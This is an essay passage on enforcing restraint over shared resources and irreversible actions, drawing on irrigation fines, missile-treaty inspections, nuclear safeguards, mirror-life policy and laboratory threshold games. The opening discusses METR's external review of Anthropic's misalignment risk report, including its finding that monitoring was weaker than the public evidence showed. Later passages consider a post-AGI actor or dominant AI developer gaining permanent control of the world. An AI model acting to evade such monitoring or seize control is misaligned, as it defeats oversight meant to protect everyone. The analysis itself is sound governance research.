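Local accountability sometimes works better than official enforcement. Norris, Michalski and Gibbs (2018), in *Community involvement works where enforcement fails*, studied turtle nests along 33 kilometres of an Amazonian river. Two years of official patrols did not reduce nest harvesting, but in a year of community management the harvest fell to 26 percent of nests, about a third of its earlier level. But residents aren't always the best supervisors of their own leaders. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*,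 by Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, compared monitoring from below with monitoring from above in an Ethiopian forest programme and found support for government oversight. These findings are compatible if what matters is that monitors and leaders answer to someone who loses when they fail.

METR's work with Anthropic shows how hard monitoring is to arrange when the monitored party owns the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low,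 mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic then agreed to give METR much more access, which Abdullahi (2026) compares to an employee's in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate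 other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly between rival powers. The evidence that best shows how far a developer has got may also help its competitors catch up. METR could at least disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it could disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, readers cannot check much of the evidence, and METR cannot make Anthropic change course.

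Rivals can also monitor each other directly. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States stationed up to 30 inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. Like the farmers at their gates in Valencia, each side checked what came out of the other's factory, and its inspectors answered to a government that would suffer if they missed a violation. The inspections continued for 13 years without any authority above the two states. Watching the gates worked for missiles because they are large, but it would miss an AI model sent out over a cable.

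The treaty did not last. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019 after years of failed efforts to resolve the dispute, and Russia kept the missile.

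## Graduated sanctions and the defection that cannot be undone

The United States accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty but found no penalty that made Russia give up the missile. Enforcement is usually easier in a local commons, because most offences are small and the offender has to go on living among the people who caught him.

The huerta of Castellón, where fines were a few pennies, left unusually good records of this, including books of fines from 1443 and 1486. Ostrom, drawing on the historian Thomas Glick's study, counts 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent were for taking water without the right to it. The others were for harming neighbours or the community, such as by flooding a road or wasting water.

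Castellón had about 1,000 irrigators. If the water came round every two weeks, each had about 25 chances a year to steal some, or 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 percent of those chances. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, irrigators passed up about 97 percent of their chances to steal.

### What a small fine achieves

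A small fine makes sense if the offender made a mistake or had a bad week, and usually this seems to have been true. Two-thirds of the people whom Castellón fined in a year did not appear in that year's book again, though some may only have become better at hiding. About a third of the irrigators would have encountered a guard in any year, so news that the guards were watching spread widely without anyone losing his farm. Catching a thief early also stopped the theft, and the community could sometimes recover what he had taken.

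Breaches can also show that a rule is wrong. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on the common mountain before the official opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late for the crop. The village made them donate to its school, a milder penalty than the usual payment in sake. Such villages could take persistent offenders' tools and horses and, in the worst cases, ostracise or banish them.

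Castellón itself is a better example of leniency than of graduation. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, point out that none of its repeat offenders received a large punishment. They found clearer escalation in trials from 1851 to 1948 in Mula, another irrigation community in south-eastern Spain. Repeat offenders there paid more than first-time offenders for the same offence. Farmers took turns as judges and could fine a thief up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wage. The average fine was 5 pesetas, about a day's wage, plus the value of the stolen water.

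Donna and Espín-Sánchez explain this with a model in which some thieves are desperate for water in a bad season and others are greedy. A judge cannot tell them apart at the first offence, but a greedy farmer is more likely to come back. A light first fine lets the desperate farmer save his trees, and a heavier second fine deters the greedy one. Even the first theft has a consequence beyond the fine, because the farmer uses up his one lightly fined offence and may need it more in a later drought. Both parts of this explanation require a later drought and a second trial.

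Formally graduated sanctions are less common than Ostrom's principles might suggest. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. The share of graduated sanctions was 7 percent in the Dutch commons, 1 percent in the Spanish and zero in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no sanction at all. In England, where manorial courts ran the commons and users had less say, 79 percent of the rules carried one. Informal punishments such as gossip leave little trace in archives, so commoners may have graduated their responses without writing them down. But the study is good evidence that a commons can last for centuries without a formal scale of penalties.

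Experimental evidence is more favourable. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) describes a laboratory game about a shared resource in which graduated sanctions did better than strict ones in the long term. Penalties also have to be enforced. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated sanctions on paper. Only the one that applied its penalties strictly managed its forest successfully.

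### When one breach is enough

The huerta of Castellón survived about four recorded thefts a week. It would almost certainly not have lasted a month if any one of them could have permanently destroyed the canals.

Most of the reasons mild penalties work disappear when a first offence is also final. The offender cannot return what he took, and the threat of a heavier penalty next time does not deter him if there will be no next time. A judge learns too late whether the offender was greedy. The other members may also be dead or under the offender's control, and so unable to punish anyone.

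Conditional cooperation also fails against irreversible actions. Ostrom's irrigators keep the rules as long as the others do, and herders can retaliate against a cheat by adding cows of their own until he gives in. But retaliating in kind against an irreversible action only adds to the damage.

The required level of compliance is therefore far higher. If *n* actors each have an independent probability *q* of defecting in any year, the chance that nobody defects in *T* years is (1 − *q*) raised to the power *nT*. With 100 actors and a yearly probability of 0.1 percent, the chance that nobody defects in a century is about 0.005 percent. On average there would be ten defections in that century, and the chance of having had none would fall below half within seven years.

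| Independent actors | Chance of a century without defection at 0.1% a year each | Yearly rate that gives a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 950 |
| 10 | 37% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 1 in 95,000 |

Castellón's 0.8 percent is a rate per opportunity, so it is not directly comparable with these rates. But a Castellón farmer with 25 opportunities a year stole about once every five years on average. For 100 actors to have a 90 percent chance of going a century without a defection, each could defect no more than about once in 95,000 years on average.

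The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If all 100 actors always behaved identically, they would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance of a safe century would be 90 percent. In a more realistic case, defections share a cause. Suppose every actor is safe in normal years, but each year brings a 1 percent chance of a crisis in which each actor has a 10 percent chance of defecting. Each actor's average risk is still 0.1 percent a year. With 100 actors, somebody is almost certain to defect in any crisis, so the chance of a safe century is the chance of having no crisis, about 37 percent.

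Correlation therefore lowers the total risk for a given individual risk, because defections cluster together and the first one already does the irreversible harm. It also changes which remedies work. Removing half of the actors in the crisis example would barely improve the odds, whereas halving the frequency of crises would raise the chance of a safe century to about 61 percent. Correlation does not help if its cause also raises the individual risks, as when one power's preparations frighten its rivals into speeding up their own.

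### A model of prevention

If nobody can punish the act afterwards, the penalty has to fall on preparation. In a simple model, an actor gains *D* if an irreversible action succeeds, keeps *V* if it holds back, and loses *F* if others catch and stop it while it is preparing. They do so with probability *p*. An attempt is then worth (1 − *p*)*D* − *pF* on average. The actor has no reason to try if this is no more than *V*, which requires

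*p* ≥ (*D* − *V*) / (*D* + *F*).

With *D* = 100, *V* = 20 and *F* = 60, the detection probability has to be at least 80/160, or 50 percent.

| Case | *D* | *V* | *F* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Heavier penalty | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40% |
| Restraint worth more | 100 | 60 | 60 | 25% |
| Much larger prize | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 92% |
| Restraint as bad as getting caught | 100 | −60 | 60 | 100% |

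Adding 40 to the value of restraint deters defection more than adding 40 to the penalty, because the actor is sure to receive *V* if it holds back but suffers *F* only if somebody catches it. This is an argument for making the peaceful future attractive to everyone able to end it, although an actor could exploit such a policy by threatening to defect unless the others give it more.

Deterrence in this model can fail in several ways. If success brings permanent control of the world, *D* may be so large that only near-certain detection would deter the actor. A power that expects a rival to destroy it may see no value in restraint, as in the last row. Somebody must also be able to impose the penalty. Detection counts toward *p* only if the other powers then stop the actor. If monitors notice 70 percent of attempts and the other powers stop 70 percent of those, *p* is 49 percent, just under the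 level required in the first row.

The more basic problem is that detection good enough to deter a calculating actor would still let half of all attempts succeed. Some actors will try anyway because they misjudge the odds, care only about winning, or sincerely think the act is good. Suppose each of the 100 actors in the earlier calculation has a 0.1 percent chance of making such an attempt each year. Stopping half of the attempts raises the chance of a safe century from 0.005 percent to only 0.7 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the other powers would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts.

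### Punishing the preparations

Most irreversible acts take preparation. An actor has to acquire materials, build facilities and run tests before it can do the harm. During that time, others can respond to an unexplained purchase with a question, to a refusal to answer with an inspection, and to a hidden facility with a much harsher sanction. Graduated sanctions then work roughly as they do in a village, because the early offences are small and the offender can still back down.

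Coevorden, the Dutch common that used graduated sanctions most in De Moor and colleagues' data, applied them to people who failed to brand their horses, bury dead animals properly or maintain fences and ditches. These failures mattered mainly because they could lead to further harm, such as sick livestock and ruined crops. Under a 1617 rule, the owner of an unbranded animal paid one daalder, then another if he had not had it branded within eight days, and lost the animal after a third warning. Another Dutch common, Raalterwoold, made officials who failed to report certain offences pay four times the offender's fine.

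An act that takes several stages to prepare also gives monitors several chances to detect it. If there are five stages and monitors have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each, they notice at least one 83 percent of the time. With a 60 percent chance per stage, the figure is 99 percent. But if one well-kept secret hides every stage, the chance stays at 30 or 60 percent however many stages there are. The calculation also treats detection at the last stage as equally useful as detection at the first, although a warning a day before the act may leave no time to respond.

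### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system for policing precursors. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material. It aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of material within about a month if the material is ready to use, and within about a year if it is low-enriched uranium. If a state does not explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty.

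Early pressure has worked. In the 1970s, the United States persuaded South Korea to give up a planned plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and in 1988 it pressed Taiwan into ending a secret weapons programme. Both governments depended on American protection, so they had a lot to lose by refusing.

North Korea had less to lose. In 1992, inspectors found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them after later tests, but North Korea kept its weapons. Other countries had fourteen years of warning and still didn't prevent the first test. They could tolerate one more nuclear power, but a similar failure would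 be a disaster if the first defection were irreversible.

Nuclear safeguards also show how hard it is to decide which precursors to punish. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms for every atom of the isotope that bombs require. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent contains 25, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 1.1. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed about 115 of the 139 atoms that must be removed to reach weapons grade. A state can do most of the enrichment legally, and the part that is clearly a violation may be short.

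### Restraint over mirror life

Biologists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, an irreversible step that nobody can yet take. Known life builds its proteins mostly from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones, and mirror life would use the opposite handedness. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through the environment with no way to recall them. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create such organisms in ten to thirty years.

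In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, published a warning about it in the journal *Science*. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, according to ECOticias. Scientists, foundations and international bodies all responded to the same evidence without a world authority forcing anyone to stop, which is how a polycentric system should work.

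This is encouraging, but it was an easy test of restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to have no substantial benefits. In the model, *D* is then smaller than *V*, and an actor who understands this will hold back even if nobody is watching. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees with that description. Such agreement would be much harder to reach about an action that one party expected to gain from.

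Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. They think someone might reject the warnings and pursue it anyway, trusting in containment or hoping for a controllable weapon. They also argue that there are few reliable early warning signs, so waiting for them before tightening the rules would offer little protection. This is a serious objection to graduated sanctions on precursors.

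The difficulty seems to be more that the precursors are ambiguous than that they are invisible. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At a 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant called for clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Another suggested that a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, might be a red line. But participants also asked how much work would remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell, and one thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers doubt that it is wise to call for moratoriums so far in advance.

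Stopping points also work only if everyone who reaches one stops. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND physical scientist argues that they guide legitimate researchers well but would not restrain somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Such a person cannot do the expensive basic research alone, so the best defence is for legitimate laboratories not to do it for them. This means stopping well short of the dangerous step and giving up some useful science. If the danger is as great as the warnings suggest, that loss seems worth accepting, though it grows with every promising drug that could only be developed by going past the stopping point.

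In the same discussion, a University of Minnesota geneticist recalls being excited to work on one part of a mirror cell, without the training in ecology or medicine that would have revealed the danger. The geneticist was invited to early conversations about the risks only because the geneticist also worked on biosafety. In the geneticist's view, self-regulation worked, but scientists were lucky to notice the problem in time.

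Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. This deliberately departs from the conditional promises that sustain a village commons, and it makes sense for an act that cannot be answered in kind. They also warn against statements that could create mistrust or start a race. An accusation over an ambiguous precursor could have that effect by suggesting to other governments that mirror life is worth having. The Carnegie Endowment proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

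### Bonds, licences and physical denial

Three other tools could strengthen sanctions on precursors. One is a bond, something valuable that each actor deposits and loses if others catch it preparing to defect. In the model's first case, a bond of 40 lowers the required detection probability from 50 to 40 percent. If the actor would lose the bond even after succeeding, the figure falls to 25 percent. But an actor that has won control of the world can probably take its deposit back. The bond would also have to grow with the prize, and someone no actor can coerce would have to hold it.

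Staged licences restore the second chance that graduated sanctions depend on. A regulator approves one step at a time and inspects the work before approving the next. It might delay the applicant after a first breach and revoke the licence after a repeated one, so it learns whether it can trust the applicant while the work is still harmless. Polycentric governance can weaken this safeguard, because an applicant can go to the laxest of several independent regulators. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear technology, tries to prevent this by having members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that no other member makes the sale instead. This solution is also polycentric, but it works only among suppliers that take part.

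Physical denial prevents a violation instead of punishing it, so it also stops people who are too desperate to care about a fine. During the drought in Shiwa, men patrolled the dikes to make stealing water impossible. For modern technologies, denial means controlling an essential input, such as plutonium, specialised equipment or computer chips.

Many independent authorities can be better or worse at denial than a single one, depending on how they divide the inputs. Suppose each of five suppliers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly selling to a dangerous buyer. If all five sell the same essential input, the buyer needs only one of them to make a mistake and has a 41 percent chance of success. The chance falls to one in 100,000 if each supplier controls a different essential input, because all five then have to make a mistake. This makes separate authorities much safer than one, as long as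 their mistakes are independent and the buyer cannot make any of the inputs itself. A post-AGI actor might be able to make several of them, and to do the basic research that is now too difficult for a lone attacker trying to create mirror life.

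## Resources with a tipping point or a fixed stock

Sanctions and physical denial both need somebody to carry them out. Some resources need less enforcement because overuse brings its own penalty. A fishery or an ice sheet may have a tipping point beyond which it collapses or changes abruptly, and users who know where that point lies have their own reason to stay short of it. A fixed stock, such as an oilfield, poses a different problem because it has no tipping point and does not renew itself on a human timescale.

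### When collapse is the penalty

In Hardin's pasture, an extra cow earned its owner 100 and cost him 15 in lost grazing, so every herder added one. Suppose one more cow would also turn the pasture to desert and cost each herder a further 1,000. A herder who expects the others to hold back would lose 915 by adding a cow, so he holds back too, without any guard or fine. But if he expects a neighbour to add one anyway, he expects to lose the pasture whatever he does, so he gains by adding one too. The threshold turns a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one in which everyone stops in time and one in which nobody does.

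The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues built a laboratory game around this idea in 2008. Six students received €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

A student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays, each student keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at that risk, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The five groups that failed at 90 percent did so even though all their members would have gained from success.

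Communication seems to help. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) used a similar game but let players propose nonbinding group targets. If a group missed the threshold, each player was certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. Every group that knew the threshold was €120 reached it.

Groups did worse when the target could be anything from €0 to €240 in steps of €20, with equal odds. A group that wanted the best average result would have paid in €100, which gave it a 46 percent chance of success. Players who each looked after themselves would have stopped at €40 or less. When groups did not know the odds, contributions became more erratic and results were worst of all. In that version, the threshold was drawn from 52 balls, whose distribution had been chosen by a participant in another room who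 did not know what they were for. Real thresholds usually resemble this last case, since nobody can list the possible tipping points of an ecosystem with agreed probabilities.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how precisely a group must know its threshold. In their game, ten players can each buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought pays €0.05 to every player. If the group's total falls short of the threshold, each player loses €15.

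Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between *Q*min and *Q*max, and the group's total is already somewhere in that range. One more chip reduces the probability of catastrophe by 1/(*Q*max − *Q*min). If *X* is the loss from catastrophe, *b* the direct return on a chip and *c*B the price of an expensive one, a self-interested player will buy the chip when

*b* + *X*/(*Q*max − *Q*min) ≥ *c*B.

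Rearranging this gives the widest range of uncertainty at which full cooperation is stable:

*Q*max − *Q*min ≤ *X*/(*c*B − *b*) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, an expensive chip removes a tenth of the risk and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chip removes only a twentieth of the risk. It is then worth €8 to the ten players together but only €0.80 to its buyer, less than it costs, so each player would rather someone else bought it. The group has the same interest in avoiding the threshold in both cases, but with the wider range its members are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

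Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction on 500 students, with ten groups for each level of uncertainty. Before buying chips, players proposed a group total and pledged their own amounts, but neither was binding.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
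|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups at 145–155 had between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of escaping. No group at 140–160 had any chance, because even the best bought only 139 chips. If all ten players had bought 16 chips, each would have finished €16 better off than if nobody had bought any. Players knew this, and their average pledge was about 15 chips at every level of uncertainty, but the wider the range, the fewer players kept their word. Non-binding communication seems to help people coordinate once they already want to cooperate, and to help much less when they are tempted to cheat.

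These results are encouraging for polycentric governance where a threshold is well known. Strangers with no court, fines or shared history usually stopped in time. But they aimed almost exactly at the threshold, and two of the ten groups missed it, one by 14 chips. That failure rate would be far too high for an irreversible action.

A larger loss moves the line, so even a poorly understood catastrophe could fall on the safe side of it. If missing the threshold cost each player €150 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range of about 158 chips, and even the 100–200 game would become a coordination problem. *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found something similar in a theoretical model. When players stood to lose other property along with their stake in the game, they cooperated more, even if the probability of disaster was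 only 20 percent. A catastrophe that would kill everyone might therefore deter people despite great uncertainty about what would trigger it.

However, *X* is the loss that each actor expects for itself. It is small for a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or for a company that expects to be sheltered from it. An actor that expects the irreversible step to give it lasting control of the world expects to gain from what the others consider a catastrophe, so even exact knowledge of the threshold will not make it stop.

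### Warnings that come too late

Science might narrow the uncertainty over time, and Hurlstone, White and Newell have run two experiments to test whether that would help. In the earlier one, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), 240 people played in groups of six with a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 made no difference, but narrowing it to $108 to $132 more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Many of those groups still failed.

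Real warnings may also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this on 750 people in 150 groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90 percent of their remaining tokens. Two sets of groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned after five rounds that it was around 150.

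| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Groups that reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | Not needed |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not tested |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Groups contributed much more after a warning, but they were not statistically significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 all along. The rules of the game may explain why. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had contributed fewer than 50 by halfway could no longer reach 150. A group that had contributed 60, about what the cooperative solution for the original range required, needed 90 of the remaining 100, so it would have failed if one player had contributed nothing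 for three rounds.

Certainty was also less effective than in earlier experiments. More than a third of groups failed despite knowing from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens. Success at that level leaves each player with 10 tokens, compared with 20 when the group needs only 100 and 4 if nobody pays anything. A higher threshold therefore leaves a group with less to protect. This is partly a feature of the game, since preventing a real catastrophe would usually save much more than the money left over. But it suggests that a long reflection would be easier to sustain if holding back left every power comfortable.

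Somebody also has to pay for the research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models players who can buy knowledge of the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. The information makes groups more successful when it is cheap but less successful when it is expensive. The model also implies that a player never gains more from the information than the cost of contributing, however large the disaster, because the information only helps that player decide whether to contribute. The group may gain far more, so leaving research to individual buyers is likely to produce too little of it. Sharing what one member has bought makes cooperation possible at lower levels of risk. False information has the opposite effect, especially when well-connected members of a network spread it. An actor who wanted to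 cross a threshold would therefore have a reason to spread it.

### Local and global enforcement in models

When the threshold is too uncertain to deter people, somebody has to enforce restraint. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares local and global enforcement in a model that supporters of polycentric governance often find encouraging. A population of 100 players forms groups of four. A group succeeds if at least three members contribute a tenth of what they own. If it fails, its members lose the rest with some probability. Players tend to copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something at random.

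Some players, called punishers, also pay a small tax towards an institution that fines those who don't contribute. A local institution works in any group with at least one punisher, while the global one covers everybody but needs 25 punishers in the population. When failure brings a 20 percent risk of loss, 56.6 percent of groups succeed on average with local institutions and only 0.05 percent with a global one. At a 50 percent risk the difference nearly disappears, with success rates of 97.6 percent and 95.3 percent respectively.

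Once the global institution has gotten nearly everyone to contribute, it has almost nobody left to fine, but punishers still pay a tax to support it. They therefore do slightly worse than ordinary contributors, and other players stop copying them. When the number of punishers drops below 25, the institution collapses everywhere at once and defectors take over. Local institutions, by contrast, can disappear in some groups and survive in others.

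This is a sensible argument against a global body that depends on voluntary payments, but a much weaker one against a central authority, which could tax its members and would not dissolve when they no longer wanted to pay.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) added rewards to the same model in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*. At a 20 percent risk, local rewards raised success to 99.87 percent, while a global scheme reached only 0.07 percent with either rewards or fines. The local figure is less impressive than it looks, because when one member pays a tax of 0.03, every contributor in the group, including that member, receives 0.3, for a total of up to 1.2 in a group of four. In another version, the size of the reward depended on how much members paid in. When the institution could only double that money, groups almost never succeeded, whatever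 mix of rewards and fines they used.

In both models, a group's failure harms only its own members, so they are a poor guide to a single shared resource. Suppose 25 groups of four depended on the same climate, any one failure would ruin it, and the groups succeeded or failed independently. If each had a 97.6 percent chance of success, all 25 would succeed about 54 percent of the time. If each had a 56.6 percent chance, all 25 would succeed less than once in a million tries. A high average success rate is therefore not enough when every group has to succeed. The global institution would do no better, so the calculation does not favour central enforcement. If the climate depended instead on the groups' combined efforts, some could fail without ruining it, and the local results would be more relevant. More recent models, including *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game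 with risk uncertainty* (2026), still confine the loss to the group that fails.

*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) models something closer to a global commons, because part of each coalition's benefits reaches everyone, including outsiders. Players cannot punish each other, and all they know about the game is how well they and others have done. In a single coalition, defectors receive the same benefit as everyone else without contributing, so defection always looks better and cooperation dies out. With many overlapping coalitions, players see that the coalitions with more contributors produce more, and cooperation can spread.

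Many coalitions do better than one here because they help players discover that contributing benefits them. Players who already understood the game would not need that help, and post-AGI actors would presumably understand it. The model also gives all players equal weight and assumes that each behaves consistently in every coalition it joins. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether many coalitions still do better than one when the largest player free-rides in all of them, which is the case that matters most for a world with one dominant AI developer. Benefits cross from one coalition to another, but the model has no shared threshold that a single coalition could push everyone past.

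A model that favours central monitoring has the opposite bias. In He, Chen and Szolnoki (2018), *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma*, players on a grid belong to five overlapping groups, each with its own pool of resources. A central body inspects groups at random and also receives reports from contributors, who give up some of their payoff to report a defector. Cooperation can then survive in conditions where it would otherwise collapse. The effect can be abrupt, as in one pair of simulations where defectors survived at a detection rate of 73.9 percent but died out at 74 percent. But the players give up nothing to fund the inspections or the punishment, and He and colleagues did not compare the central body with local ones.

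| Model | What did better | Who pays for enforcement | Who suffers when a group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2013 | Local fines over global ones, mainly at low risk | Volunteers | That group |
| Sun and colleagues | Local rewards | Volunteers, who may pay far less than the rewards are worth | That group |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019 | Many overlapping coalitions over one | Nobody, since there is none | Mostly its members, though others receive fewer spillovers |
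| He and colleagues | Central monitoring over none | An outside body, at no cost to players | Users of that pool |

None of these models compares a well-funded central authority with well-funded local authorities managing a resource that any single group could destroy for everyone. That comparison would be the most useful for irreversible actions.

### Oil, ancient water and other fixed stocks

Users of a forest or fishery can aim for a sustainable yield, the amount they can take every year without reducing the stock. For a fixed stock, that amount is zero. A reserve of 10,000 units lasts 100 years at 100 units a year and 1,000 years at 10, but any steady rate of use eventually exhausts it. Users therefore have to decide how fast to use the stock and how to divide it.

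Shared access makes users draw down a reserve too fast. Suppose ten users share one reserve and will later divide whatever is left equally. A user who saves a unit gets back a tenth of it, so he gains by saving only if the unit will be worth more than ten times as much later. If it will be worth three times as much, none of them will save, even though all ten would be better off if everyone waited.

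American oilfields followed this logic for much of the twentieth century. Under the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. Owners drilled more wells than the field needed and pumped as fast as they could. Pumping too fast also reduced the total amount of oil recovered, because it lowered the underground pressure that pushes oil towards the wells and left some of it trapped.

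The usual remedy is unitization, in which one operator runs the whole oil field and the owners divide the proceeds. It can produce more oil at lower cost, so everyone could gain. Yet in 1947 the economist Joe Bain counted only about a dozen fully unitized fields among some 3,000 in the United States. In 1975, field-wide units still produced only about 20 percent of the oil in Texas and 38 percent in Oklahoma.

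The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins traced the failures mainly to disputes over shares. The value of a tract depended on the rock beneath it, and its owner usually knew more about that than the neighbours did. An owner with a favourable position could also gain by staying out, since oil would keep moving towards his wells while the others held back. Talks often lasted for years. In the Slaughter field in West Texas, owners agreed only on 28 separate units, and operators then spent about $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them.

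Oklahoma helped by passing a law that let a large majority of owners compel the rest to join a unit, while Texas had no such law. On federal land, the government helped by encouraging companies to form a unit before they drilled, when nobody yet knew which tracts were best and equal treatment looked fair to everyone. The same reasoning suggests that rival powers should agree on how to divide the resources of space before any power can reach them. But the oil companies were about equally ignorant at that stage, whereas a power that knows it leads in AI already has some idea who would win a race and may see no reason to accept an equal share.

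Fossil groundwater, which fell as rain thousands of years ago and receives almost no new supply, raises the same problem between countries. Jordan and Saudi Arabia share an aquifer that Jordanians call the Disi and Saudis call the Saq. Saudi Arabia used its fossil groundwater to grow wheat in the desert and was a major exporter by the early 1990s, but later phased out the programme. Jordan built a pipeline from the Disi to Amman, which opened in 2013 and carries about 100 million cubic metres a year.

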